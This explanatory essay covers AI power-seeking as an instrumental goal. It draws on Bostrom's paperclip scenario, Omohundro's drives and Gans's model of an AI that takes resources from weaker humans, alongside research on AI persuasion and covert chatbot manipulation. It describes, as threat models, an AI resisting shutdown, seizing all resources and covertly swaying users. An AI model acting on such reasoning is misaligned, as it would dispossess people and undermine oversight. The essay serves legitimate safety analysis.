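# Power as an Instrumental Goal: What Influence over Others Costs, and When Seeking the Most of It Is Optimal

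## Power as a means to other goals

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers often treat power over others as an instrumental goal, which is something an agent pursues only because it helps achieve a final goal, one the agent values for its own sake. For someone saving up for a house, money is an instrumental goal and the house is a final one. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions for their results, including a person, a firm, a state or a sufficiently capable AI system. Power means the ability to take resources from others whether or not they agree.

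Much of the recent interest in the subject comes from an argument about advanced AI. According to the argument, a machine with a dull and harmless-looking goal might try to dominate people because doing so would help it achieve that goal, even if nobody had built it to want domination. How far such a machine would go depends on what it would gain and lose by seeking power, and economists have a standard way of working that out.

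### Some terms from economics

An agent's payoff is a number that measures how well things turn out by the agent's own standard. For a baker who cares only about money, it is the day's profit. The marginal gain from an activity is what one more unit of it brings in, and the marginal cost is what that unit uses up. If the baker keeps the shop open for a ninth hour, the marginal gain is what customers spend in that hour, and the marginal cost is the wages and flour.

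A cost is convex when each additional unit costs at least as much as the one before. Total wages are convex in opening hours if staff earn the ordinary rate for eight hours and overtime after that. A flat hourly rate is also convex, since the ninth hour costs as much as the eighth.

Most shops close some time in the evening, when another hour would cost more than it brought in. Their closing time is an interior optimum, a best choice strictly between the extremes, where marginal gain equals marginal cost. A motorway petrol station stays open all night, and a shop in an abandoned village never opens. These are corner solutions, best choices at one end of the range. At a corner, marginal gain need not equal marginal cost. Another hour might still be profitable for the petrol station, but it is already open for all 24.

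Last comes the constraint, which is the limit on what an agent can have: a family can eat only what its wages buy.

### The paperclip argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence, a mind that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose programmers had mistakenly made paperclip production its top goal. Such a machine might convert "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Bostrom returned to the example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the AI starts out as the manager of a factory. The machine's goal has nothing to do with people, but it harms them because they hold things it can use and might try to stop it.

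The AI researcher Steve Omohundro similarly argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that a chess robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal. A later post on his website, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), states the point about resources without considering the downsides of acquiring them: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, then you should try to get more resources.

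In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave a fuller statement of the same idea, one that does take cost into account. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with many different final goals would share certain instrumental goals. (He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and hardly anyone has an urge to file a tax return, though doing so is an instrumental goal for most adults.) He argued that even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could gather resources without limit to keep recounting the paperclips, but only if doing so had no relevant cost. The effort may often not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to acquire resources, or that compete with others of similar strength. In Bostrom's version, then, how far an agent would go in acquiring resources already depended on the cost, though he did not model that cost.

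### How power enters the choice

The economist Joshua Gans, of the University of Toronto, did build one. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018), he looked for the conditions under which a paperclip-making AI would end up with everything. He posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in November 2017, issued it as a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2018, and published it in *AI & Society* in 2026. Its main conclusion is reassuring and concerns AIs that must delegate the pursuit of power to other AIs. The paper's earlier account of power does not depend on that conclusion.

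In this account the AI chooses a power level, *y*, from 0 (weakest) to 1 (as strong as the strongest human). At any level it can take whatever belongs to the people weaker than itself. Reaching the level also uses resources up. The difference is its net resources, *N*(*y*), and these are all it has for making paperclips. Its payoff is therefore

π(*N*(*y*)),

where π stands for the process that turns resources into paperclips, or into whatever else the final goal may be. Power, Gans writes, "does not enter directly into the payoffs of the AI." It enters through the constraint. The decision sets the power level, the power level sets the resources, and the resources set the payoff. Overtime works the same way in a household that cares about nothing except dinner. The hours do not make anyone happier or sadder in themselves, and yet the family thinks hard about how many to work.

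Such an agent does not value power for its own sake. Suppose, for example, using invented numbers, that the AI would have 30 tonnes of steel after costs at a power level of either 0.4 or 0.7. It has no reason to prefer one level to the other. If a level of 0.5 would leave it with 31 tonnes, it chooses 0.5, even though 0.7 would give it more power.

Other models include power directly in the payoff. Poulshock (2016), in *An Abstract Model of Historical Processes*, simulated struggles among agents who want to be powerful both in absolute terms and compared with everyone else. Each agent's payoff is roughly its own power, with an exponent of 2.5, divided by the sum of the squares of everyone's power. If two agents each have a power of 1, each has a payoff of one half. If one loses all its power, the other's payoff doubles to 1, even though its own power has not changed. Gans's AI would get no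 such benefit if a neighbour's goods were destroyed, because it would have less to take.

### The same idea as a causal diagram

Computer scientists draw chains of this kind as causal influence diagrams. Each variable is a point, or node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first affects the second. One node stands for the agent's decision and another for its payoff. The rest describe the world. For the paperclip AI the diagram is a single line:

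decision → power → resources → payoff

The cost of power does not need a separate arrow here because it depends only on the power level, and so affects the payoff through the same path as power.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used such diagrams to define when an agent has a reason to control something that lies between its decision and its payoff. Start from the agent's best decision and work out the expected payoff. Then change one thing only: give the variable in the middle, *X*, the value that it would have had under some other decision, *d*, and leave the agent's actual decision and all its other effects alone. If the expected payoff comes out different, and would do so for every optimal way of deciding, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on *X*. In symbols, with *U* for the payoff and *X*<sub>d</sub> for the substituted value, the condition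 is

E[*U* with *X* set to *X*<sub>d</sub>] ≠ E[*U*].

In the steel example, the AI's best choice was a power level of 0.5. Suppose its power were instead at the level a lower-effort decision would have produced, say 0.1, and that this left it with 8 tonnes of steel instead of 31. The payoff changes, so the AI has an instrumental control incentive on power. This kind of incentive can also be a reason to limit power. If every unit of power lowered the payoff overall, the AI would have an incentive to keep its power at zero.

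Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an incentive of this kind on *X* exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the payoff. In their example, a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the user's later opinions lie on the path and the system may have a reason to manipulate them. The researchers propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. This removes the incentive, because changes of opinion no longer affect the reward. In the original setup, the system would gain if it could set the opinions the user started with, but it has no incentive of this kind to do so because no arrow leads to them from its decision. Similarly, a chess program that can only move pieces would gain from power, but its moves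 can't affect how much power it has.

The path criterion is easy to use because it holds whatever the quantities are, but a path shows only that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce an incentive. Everitt and colleagues also point out that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives. An analyst who wants to know how much power the AI would acquire has to attach functions to the arrows, one for the benefit of each level of power and one for its cost. Gans's model adds these functions.

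### Telling the two kinds of agent apart

An agent that wants power only to get steel may look very much like one that wants power for its own sake. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to identify an agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would suit it just as well, were that action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would not set the fire if the money were certain to arrive without it. He would still set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend the damage to the car.

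The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready, because it would skip any of these steps whose result was guaranteed anyway. Ward and colleagues proved that intention in this sense requires the same path of arrows as an instrumental control incentive, so they treat it as an account of instrumental goals.

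Applied directly to power, however, the test does not distinguish agents that want power for its own sake from those that want it as a means. The paperclip AI would stop making sacrifices for power if it could get power without them, and so would a tyrant who loved power for itself. To tell them apart, one has to change the link between power and what it brings. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) works out the formal version with a mouse on ice. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Three times in four it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the ice is changed so that the mouse usually slips, a mouse that knows this will set off to the left in order to land on the right, so it seems to care where it stands. But if getting the cheese no longer depends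 on where the mouse stands, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only because of the cheese.

The equivalent test for power is to break the link from power to resources, let the agent know, and see what it does. An agent that sought power only for the resources stops, because seeking power now uses resources without bringing any in. An agent that values power in itself has a payoff more like π(*N*(*y*)) + *v*(*y*), where *v* is the value it places on power apart from the resources. Breaking the link doesn't remove *v*(*y*), so this agent keeps seeking power, though perhaps less of it now that power no longer brings in resources.

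The test is hard to carry out because it has two requirements. First, the agent must have resources of its own. Gans's AI starts with none, so if it could not seize any, it could not acquire power even if it valued power for its own sake, and it would behave just like an AI that wanted power only as a means. Second, the test must remove every useful effect of power. If power also protected the AI from people who wanted to switch it off, an AI that cared only about paperclips would still acquire some after it could no longer seize anything.

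The system may also be unable to respond to the change. Kenton and colleagues note that a policy learned by trial and error generally stays fixed once training ends, so they count the policy and its training process together as the agent. If a trained system keeps seeking power after the change, it may value power itself, or it may be repeating what used to work.

Ward and colleagues discuss a real case with this structure. Researchers trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun that had the coin in its normal place at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with coins in many different places did go for the coin. On the ordinary levels, nobody could have told from the first agent's behaviour whether it was after the coin or the end of the level, because the two were always together.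 Power and resources usually come together in much the same way.

### Power over others and ability in general

Gans distinguishes power from capability, although in everyday speech a powerful machine is just a very capable one. According to *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, the Digitopoly blog post that announced his paper, the paperclip AI needs a way to turn all kinds of resources into paperclips and a way to take those resources from the people who have them. Better metallurgy, or a method for making paperclips out of wood, would meet the first need. The model represents this productive skill with its own symbol, θ, separate from power over others. Gans stresses in a summary for the economics site VoxEU that both take resources to develop, but people have little reason to mind an AI that only gets better at its job.

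In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would plausibly be very powerful because it would plan better than anyone and invent better technology. Gans accepts that a clever machine could learn to overpower people, but in his account it has no power when it is first switched on, however clever it is. He treats the learning as an investment that the machine has to choose and give up resources for.

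Gans's boundary is blurry in one place. The techniques he lists for acquiring resources from others range from new ways of trading to violence, but a person who sells steel at an agreed price has not lost it in the way a robbed person has.

Still, the distinction changes what the older arguments establish. Much of Bostrom's 2012 case for acquiring unlimited resources concerns matter that nobody owns. Once an agent had built and launched one working self-copying probe, its copies could spread through an uninhabited universe without further investment. This would take superb engineering but no power over anyone. Wanting more resources is a reason to seek power over others only where the resources already have owners.

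## What power buys: resources taken from the weaker

To work out what someone gains from power, Gans uses a rule for who can take what from whom. The rule comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), which describes an economy with no police, courts or prices.

### The jungle economy

In the textbook model of a market, people start out with goods and trade them. The jungle model instead starts by ranking people from strongest to weakest. Everybody knows the ranking, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has, with or without consent. Strength need not be physical. The textbook chapter *Welfare Properties of “Jungle” Exchange* gives the example of academic departments where a senior professor has the right to claim a junior colleague's office.

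A jungle equilibrium, as Piccione and Rubinstein define it, is a division of goods in which no agent could do better by adding to its own goods those of one weaker agent, or goods that nobody holds. Such a division results when the strongest agent takes whatever it likes best, the second strongest chooses from what is left, and so on down the ranking.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla, listed from strongest to weakest, live on an island with 10 tonnes of steel. Ana can use 5 tonnes, Ben 4 and Carla 3, and any more is worthless to them. Ana takes 5, Ben takes 4, and Carla gets the remaining 1. She would like 2 more but cannot take them from anyone. Ben could take her tonne but has no use for it. The split is the same whoever starts with the steel. If Carla had all 10 tonnes at first, Ana would take 5 and Ben 4, leaving Carla with 1.

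If Carla overtakes Ben, she chooses second, takes 3 tonnes and leaves him with 2. The promotion is worth 2 tonnes to her, so she would give up as much as 2 tonnes to get it. The example adapts the "pie jungle" in Richter and Rubinstein's *No Prices No Games* (2024), which also shows that in a jungle where people take houses, moving up the ranking never makes an agent worse off, because an agent that chooses earlier has more to choose from.

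In these models, however, nobody can spend resources to raise their rank. Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026), in *The Market and the Jungle*, let people choose their occupations but still draw the ranking at random, though they acknowledge that people might well invest in a higher rank. Gans lets one agent, the AI, make that investment.

The example depends on the limits on what Ana and Ben can use. If Ana could use any amount of steel, she would take all ten tonnes, an outcome that Piccione and Rubinstein call uninteresting. They defend the limits by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They think endless desire for wealth has more to do with status and influence and needs a different kind of model. A paperclip AI has no such limit as long as it can turn more resources into more paperclips.

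### Taking from many people at once

Piccione and Rubinstein let agents consider robbing only one weaker agent at a time, and proved that this restriction changes nothing as long as preferences are smooth enough. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) examines cases where it does matter. In one, a strong agent has no shoes, one weaker agent has a left shoe and another has a right shoe. A single shoe is useless, so a strong agent that can rob only one of them robs neither. Houba and colleagues therefore let each agent consider taking goods from all the weaker agents at once. The equilibria are then exactly the divisions that result when agents choose in order of strength.

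Gans relies on this version. His model has a continuum of humans, one at every strength *s* from 0 to 1, so each holds a vanishingly small part of the total, and robbing any one of them would bring in practically nothing. Write *f*(*s*) for the holdings of the human at strength *s*. The AI's takings at power level *y* are the total owned by everyone weaker:

*F*(*y*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*y*</sup> *f*(*s*) d*s*.

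The integral adds up holdings from the weakest person to the person at *y*. If people hold 100 tonnes of steel in total, spread evenly, then *F*(*y*) = 100*y*, and a power level of 0.3 brings in 30 tonnes. If holdings instead rise in proportion to strength, so that *f*(*s*) = 200*s*, then *F*(*y*) = 100*y*², and the same power level brings in 9 tonnes.

An agent whose power rises slightly above *y* can take resources from the people at *y*, so the marginal gain from power is *f*(*y*), the resources held at that point in the ranking. This gain grows with power if stronger people are also richer, and is largest at low levels of power if the weak hold most of the wealth.

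### When a strong AI takes everything

Before asking how an AI might acquire power, Gans considers one that already has it. His Proposition 1 states that the AI ends up with all resources, in the only possible equilibrium, if two conditions hold. The AI must be stronger than every human, which means a strength above 1. And its payoff must still be rising when it holds *X*, the total of all resources:

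∂π(*X*)/∂*x* > 0.

In other words, the last tonne in the world would still make some paperclips.

Gans omits the proof as trivial, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the AI has less than everything, whoever has the rest is weaker. The AI would do better with all of it, so it takes the rest. Once it has everything, nobody is strong enough to take anything back. Its payoff may stop rising for a while as it gains resources, as with the single shoe, but an AI that can take from everyone at once can skip that stage.

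Both conditions are necessary. If some human is stronger than the AI, the AI can't take that person's goods and could lose its own to them. If the AI's payoff stops rising before it has everything, it has no reason to take the rest, just as Ana stops at 5 tonnes. A goal of making endless paperclips does not by itself satisfy the second condition, since an AI that could use only certain metals would leave everything else alone.

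The AI can choose a power level no higher than 1. That is enough in practice, because at that level nobody is stronger than the AI, and the one person it cannot rob holds a negligible amount.

### What the takings leave out

*F*(*y*) counts everything the weaker people own as a gain to the AI. This is right only if using power takes no resources. Gans's AI spends resources to reach a power level but none to rob people afterwards. Richter and Rubinstein describe a stronger agent who turns up at the door and an occupant who moves out. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook account of the same model explains that the occupant leaves without a fight because she knows she would lose. People who are less sure of losing may resist.

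The model also works only if agents can be put in a single ranking by power. Richter and Rubinstein imagine that one agent beats another by being better in two out of three respects: agility, speed and strength. Agent 1 may then beat agent 2, who beats agent 3, who beats agent 1. In that case, no single number such as *y* could describe each agent's power.

People also can't join forces in this model. If Ben and Carla could act together, Ana might not be able to take anything from either of them. Similarly, an AI as strong as the strongest human might still be weaker than ten ordinary people together. Piccione and Razin (2009), in *Coalition formation under power relations*, start from the power of groups instead, and the ranking of individuals depends on which groups they form. *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, gives conditions under which the ruling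 coalition excludes the most powerful individuals, so becoming stronger could leave an agent with less.

Finally, the total is fixed. Seizure destroys nothing, and people go on producing as much as before even though they expect to lose it.

### Gains that someone stronger can take

The model has an internal tension at power levels below 1. An AI at level 0.6 can take resources from everyone weaker, but by the same rule everyone stronger can take resources from the AI. Gans notes that a newly activated AI has no special means of protecting its own resources, and he later mentions self-protection as a reason for it to develop power. Yet his formula for net resources, *N*(*y*) = *F*(*y*) − *c*(*y*), subtracts only the cost of power, *c*(*y*), and leaves out what anyone stronger could take from the AI.

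Suppose instead that stronger people would take all of weaker people's resources. In the table below, which uses invented figures, people hold 100 tonnes spread evenly, and reaching level *y* takes 80*y*² tonnes.

| Power level | Takings | Cost of power | Net resources if gains are safe | Net resources if stronger people take everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 3.2 | 16.8 | 0 |
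| 0.4 | 40 | 12.8 | 27.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 28.8 | 31.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 51.2 | 28.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

If the AI's gains are safe, its best level of power is 0.625, where it has just over 31 tonnes. If they are not safe, every level below 1 leaves it with nothing, so it chooses level 1, where it has 20 tonnes. In that case, if reaching level 1 used up 120 tonnes, more than there is to take, the AI would have no reason to seek any power. More generally, an AI whose gains are not safe chooses maximal power if *F*(1) − *c*(1) is positive, and otherwise may as well choose none.

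In this example, the top becomes the best choice even if stronger people take only a little over a third of the AI's net resources whenever it is below level 1, because the most it could keep below that level would then be less than 20 tonnes.

The same danger makes it harder to become the most powerful. Gans's AI can increase its power only by using up resources it has already taken from weaker people. If stronger people take all of those resources partway through, the AI cannot increase its power further.

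Whether they would do so depends on why they have not already robbed everyone else. In a jungle where everybody wanted more, the strongest human would own everything before the AI arrived. If holdings are spread across the population, as *f*(*s*) allows, something must be holding the strong back. If they already have enough, as Ana does when she leaves Ben his 4 tonnes, the AI's gains are safe too and Gans's formula is correct. But if they hold back because they respect the law, they may well make an exception for goods that the AI has stolen. The AI's best protection might then be to use the steel before anyone comes for it, which works if it cares how many paperclips it makes and not who ends up with them.

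*The Emergence of Enforcement* (Anderlini, Felli and Piccione, 2024) models a jungle where robbing people is costly, but less so when the victim has accumulated stolen wealth. Agents 2 and 3 have 100 units each, or 110 each if they cooperate. If no one else is around, agent 2 does better by robbing agent 3 of 80 units, even after costs. That changes when the model includes agent 1, who is stronger than both. If agents 2 and 3 cooperate, agent 1 takes 40 units from each and leaves them with 70. If agent 2 robs agent 3 of 80 units instead, agent 1 takes 120 from agent 2 alone. Agent 2 then has 60 units before subtracting the cost of the robbery, and would have done better to cooperate.

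Agent 2 has power over agent 3 in both cases but uses it only when nobody stronger is present. The result depends on the stolen goods being easy to store, like grain. Anderlini and colleagues acknowledge that a successful thief might also spend the proceeds on defence, which would have the opposite effect, but they leave this out of the model.

### Taking as a threat before trade

An agent may also take goods in order to bargain with them. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025), the stronger of two agents can use force first and trade afterwards. Property rights protect part of what the weaker agent has, so the stronger one can impose only some divisions of the goods.

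Their worked example has 4 units each of two goods, such as rice and beans, and both agents prefer a mixture. If no trade could follow the seizure, the stronger agent would choose the division it likes best among those it can impose. It would take 2 units of rice and about 2.7 of beans, leaving the other agent 2 of rice and about 1.3 of beans. But both could then gain by trading, and a stronger agent that expects a trade will consider it when deciding what to seize.

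If the stronger agent can dictate the terms of the swap, it takes only 1 unit of rice but all 4 units of beans. This is a worse meal than it could have had, but it leaves the weaker agent with only rice and a strong need to trade. After the swap, the stronger agent has 3.25 units of each good and the weaker agent has 0.75 of each. If the weaker agent can dictate the terms, the stronger agent seizes its favourite division instead, and has about 2.3 units of each good after the swap.

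Houba and Luttens conclude that the pure taking outcome is "rarely the correct snapshot" of the economy when trade begins. It is rarely the final outcome either, because some swap would usually benefit both sides.

Gans's model has only one resource, so agents have nothing to trade after a seizure. With several resources, *F*(*y*) could understate what limited power is worth. In Houba and Luttens's model, a stronger agent whose force has limits always ends up at least as well off as its preferred seizure alone would leave it, and usually better off if it has any bargaining power. An agent strong enough to take everything gains nothing by bargaining afterwards, because its victim has nothing left to offer.

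## What power costs, and whether the cost is convex

The jungle model shows what an AI could take at each level of power, but the AI's net gain also depends on the cost of power, *c*(*y*). Gans applies this cost to every method of gaining power, from better bargaining to violence.

Gans assumes that the cost of power is non-decreasing, so more power never costs less in total, and convex, so each equal increase in power costs at least as much as the last. If an AI spends 10 tonnes of steel going from a power level of 0.1 to 0.2, it must spend at least 10 tonnes going from 0.8 to 0.9. Gans gives no data or argument for either assumption. He also assumes that each further unit of effort put into research on paperclip production adds no more than the last. Economists often assume diminishing returns like these because they make the best choice easier to find, but that doesn't settle whether the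 pursuit of power works this way.

### Why each step might cost more

An AI that could choose its victims would start with the easiest and work upwards. Suppose five people would take 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3 tonnes to overpower. The AI's running total would be 1, 3, 6, 10 and then 15 tonnes. The total would be convex whatever the five numbers were, because each person takes at least as much as the one before. But this assumes that overpowering one person doesn't change how much it takes to overpower another.

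The cost of power is not necessarily convex just because stronger people are harder to overcome. In Gans's model, the AI bears the cost of a level of power once, not once for each person it overcomes. An army that can defeat the strongest person can defeat everyone else too, so each step up the ranking adds only the difference between the cost of overcoming one person and the next. The cost is convex if these differences widen towards the top, as they would if most people had a lock on the door, a few had guards and one or two had armies.

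A third reason concerns the agent's own organisation. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that firms cannot grow without limit because the people at the top gradually lose control. A growing firm needs more workers, then managers for the workers, then managers for the managers. Each person who passes orders down or information up through these levels distorts the message a little. Williamson cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which eighteen people in turn copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. As the firm grows, the person at the top can also learn about its new parts only by knowing less about the old ones.

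*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out Williamson's model. Each manager has *s* subordinates, and a fraction α of each subordinate's work serves the manager's aims. With *n* levels, there are *s*<sup>*n*−1</sup> workers at the bottom, but only a fraction α<sup>*n*−1</sup> of their work serves the aims of the person at the top. Useful output is therefore proportional to (α*s*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

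The table below uses invented figures. Each manager has ten subordinates, α is 0.9, workers at the bottom earn 1 unit each, and pay doubles at each level above.

| Levels | Workers at the bottom | Useful output | Total wages | Wages per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 100 | 81 | 124 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 729 | 1,248 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 6,561 | 12,496 | 1.90 |

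Control loss makes the cost convex, but only slightly unless control is poor. In a large organisation, total wages are roughly proportional to output raised to the power ln *s* / ln(α*s*), which is about 1.05 here. A thousandfold increase in output would cost about 1,400 times as much. If subordinates carried out only half of what their superiors intended, the exponent would be 1.43, and the same increase would cost nearly 20,000 times as much.

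Williamson argued that this loss occurs even when subordinates want exactly what their superiors want, so it is a separate problem from the risk that a delegate will turn on whoever appointed it. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that no human organisation can raise α to 1. Software can copy an order exactly, so an organisation of AI systems might lose much less at each level, though whoever was at the top would still have limited attention.

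The same two researchers suggest that control also decays with time. In their simulation of one superior and one subordinate, control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs. This is weak evidence, because the simulation produced no collapse until they added the assumption that poor requests for information lead to disproportionately poor answers.

### When influence grows with the logarithm of spending

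There is one common pattern of diminishing returns that always makes the cost convex. Suppose that influence, *I*, grows with the logarithm of spending, *S*:

*I* = *b* ln(1 + *S*/*k*),

where *b* and *k* are positive constants. Solving for *S* gives the cost of any amount of influence:

*S* = *k*(e<sup>*I*/*b*</sup> − 1).

This cost grows exponentially with influence, so it is convex. If *b* and *k* are both 1, one unit of influence costs 1.7 in total, two cost 6.4, three cost 19.1 and four cost 53.6. Once the budget is large, each extra unit of influence requires multiplying the budget by about e<sup>1/*b*</sup>.

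Researchers have found roughly this pattern in persuasion. Persuasion is a useful case because, as Gans notes, philosophers usually expect an AI to get its first resources by persuading people or trading with them. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten US policy issues. They then surveyed 25,982 Americans, some of whom had read one of the messages and others none. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points on a 100-point scale. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's size, measured in parameters, went with another 1.26 points.

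At that rate, each additional point of persuasion requires a model about 2.2 times as large. If spending is proportional to size, the cost grows exponentially with influence. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models of the time, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion.

The larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text on the right topic. The leading models already did this perfectly, so the researchers expected short messages to stop getting more persuasive soon. But models can also hold conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that talking with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

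This later research involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Size again brought diminishing returns. Ten times as much training computation was associated with a gain of only 1.59 points, so a gain of five points would take about 1,400 times as much. Yet two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. The exponential curve therefore describes the resources needed when the method stays the same. A better method can lower the whole curve, and an agent seeking influence can use its resources to find one.

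### Why each step might cost less

Gans sets *c*(0) to zero, and a convex cost that starts at zero cannot include a fixed cost, which an agent must bear before it gains any power. But fixed costs are common. For example, someone who wants to control other people's computers may spend months looking for a security flaw and gain no control until they find one.

After that, gaining further power may take very little effort. In *Class Breaks*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016) describes flaws that open up a whole class of systems at once, such as every computer running a particular operating system. One clever person works out the attack and writes software to automate it. Once the attacker has broken into the first computer, breaking into the thousandth takes almost no further effort. The argument about easy targets fails here because it assumed that overpowering one victim does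 not change how hard the others are to overpower.

People differ, but a method of persuasion that works on one person may work on many. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of tailoring a model's arguments to each person, using information such as their age, politics and reasons for their views. Tailoring increased the persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. A persuader would therefore lose little by using one method on everybody, and could spread the cost of developing it over the whole population.

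Power can also make it easier to gain more power. An army that captures a weapons factory can equip more soldiers, and a persuader can learn from past conversations. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the first model produced at least twelve candidate replies, and the second picked the most promising. This raised the effect of a small, 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same technique added only 0.63 points on average to models from the leading companies, so the benefit of past conversations may shrink as models improve.

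If all these forces apply, the cost curve is S-shaped. It rises steeply at first, while the agent pays its fixed costs and looks for a method that works, then flattens as the agent uses that method on one person after another. It steepens again near the maximum, because the remaining people are the best defended and the agent's own organisation is becoming hard to control. For example, reaching a power level of 0.2 might take 20 tonnes of steel, 0.4 might take 25, 0.6 might take 30, 0.8 might take 45 and the maximum might take 80. The first step takes 20 tonnes and the second only 5, so the curve is not convex overall, although it is convex from 0.2 upwards. With a curve like this, a little power may not be worth the steel it takes, even when a lot of power is.

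Where an agent starts on the curve also matters. An AI system's developers have already paid to train it, so it may start with skills that would be expensive for others to acquire.

### What it costs to reach people

The results on model size concern how far a persuader can move each person. The cost of reaching more people may behave quite differently. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people, who did not know which kind of persuader they had. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy issues and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

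Practising against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. They matched it only when the researchers made it write short replies at human speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

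A campaign that relies on human persuaders has to hire more of them as it grows, and it can hire the best first only if it can identify them. The researchers paid professional canvassers £140 an hour. A campaign that relies on software mainly needs more computing, so the cost of each additional conversation may stay flat or fall.

People still have to be willing to listen. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to get that attention some other way. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments guarantee the first step, including the survey experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*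 (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), in which leading models persuaded people more effectively than standard campaign advertisements did.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps together. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 registered US voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

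Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

Part of the difficulty was finding conversations where basic income could come up. The researchers had picked the topic because it bears on everyday subjects such as work and money, and after five weeks they added an economic news story and suggested questions to encourage such conversations. Even so, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the covert group. But lack of exposure doesn't explain everything. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most chances to raise the topic had 2.4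 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. The covert arguments were short asides, and repeating them seems to have added little.

Even though the chatbot's instructions were so restrained, members of the covert group were slightly more likely to think it was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company seeking a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, and either would make the manipulation easier to notice. The cost of covert influence may therefore rise steeply even when computing is almost free, because users can leave.

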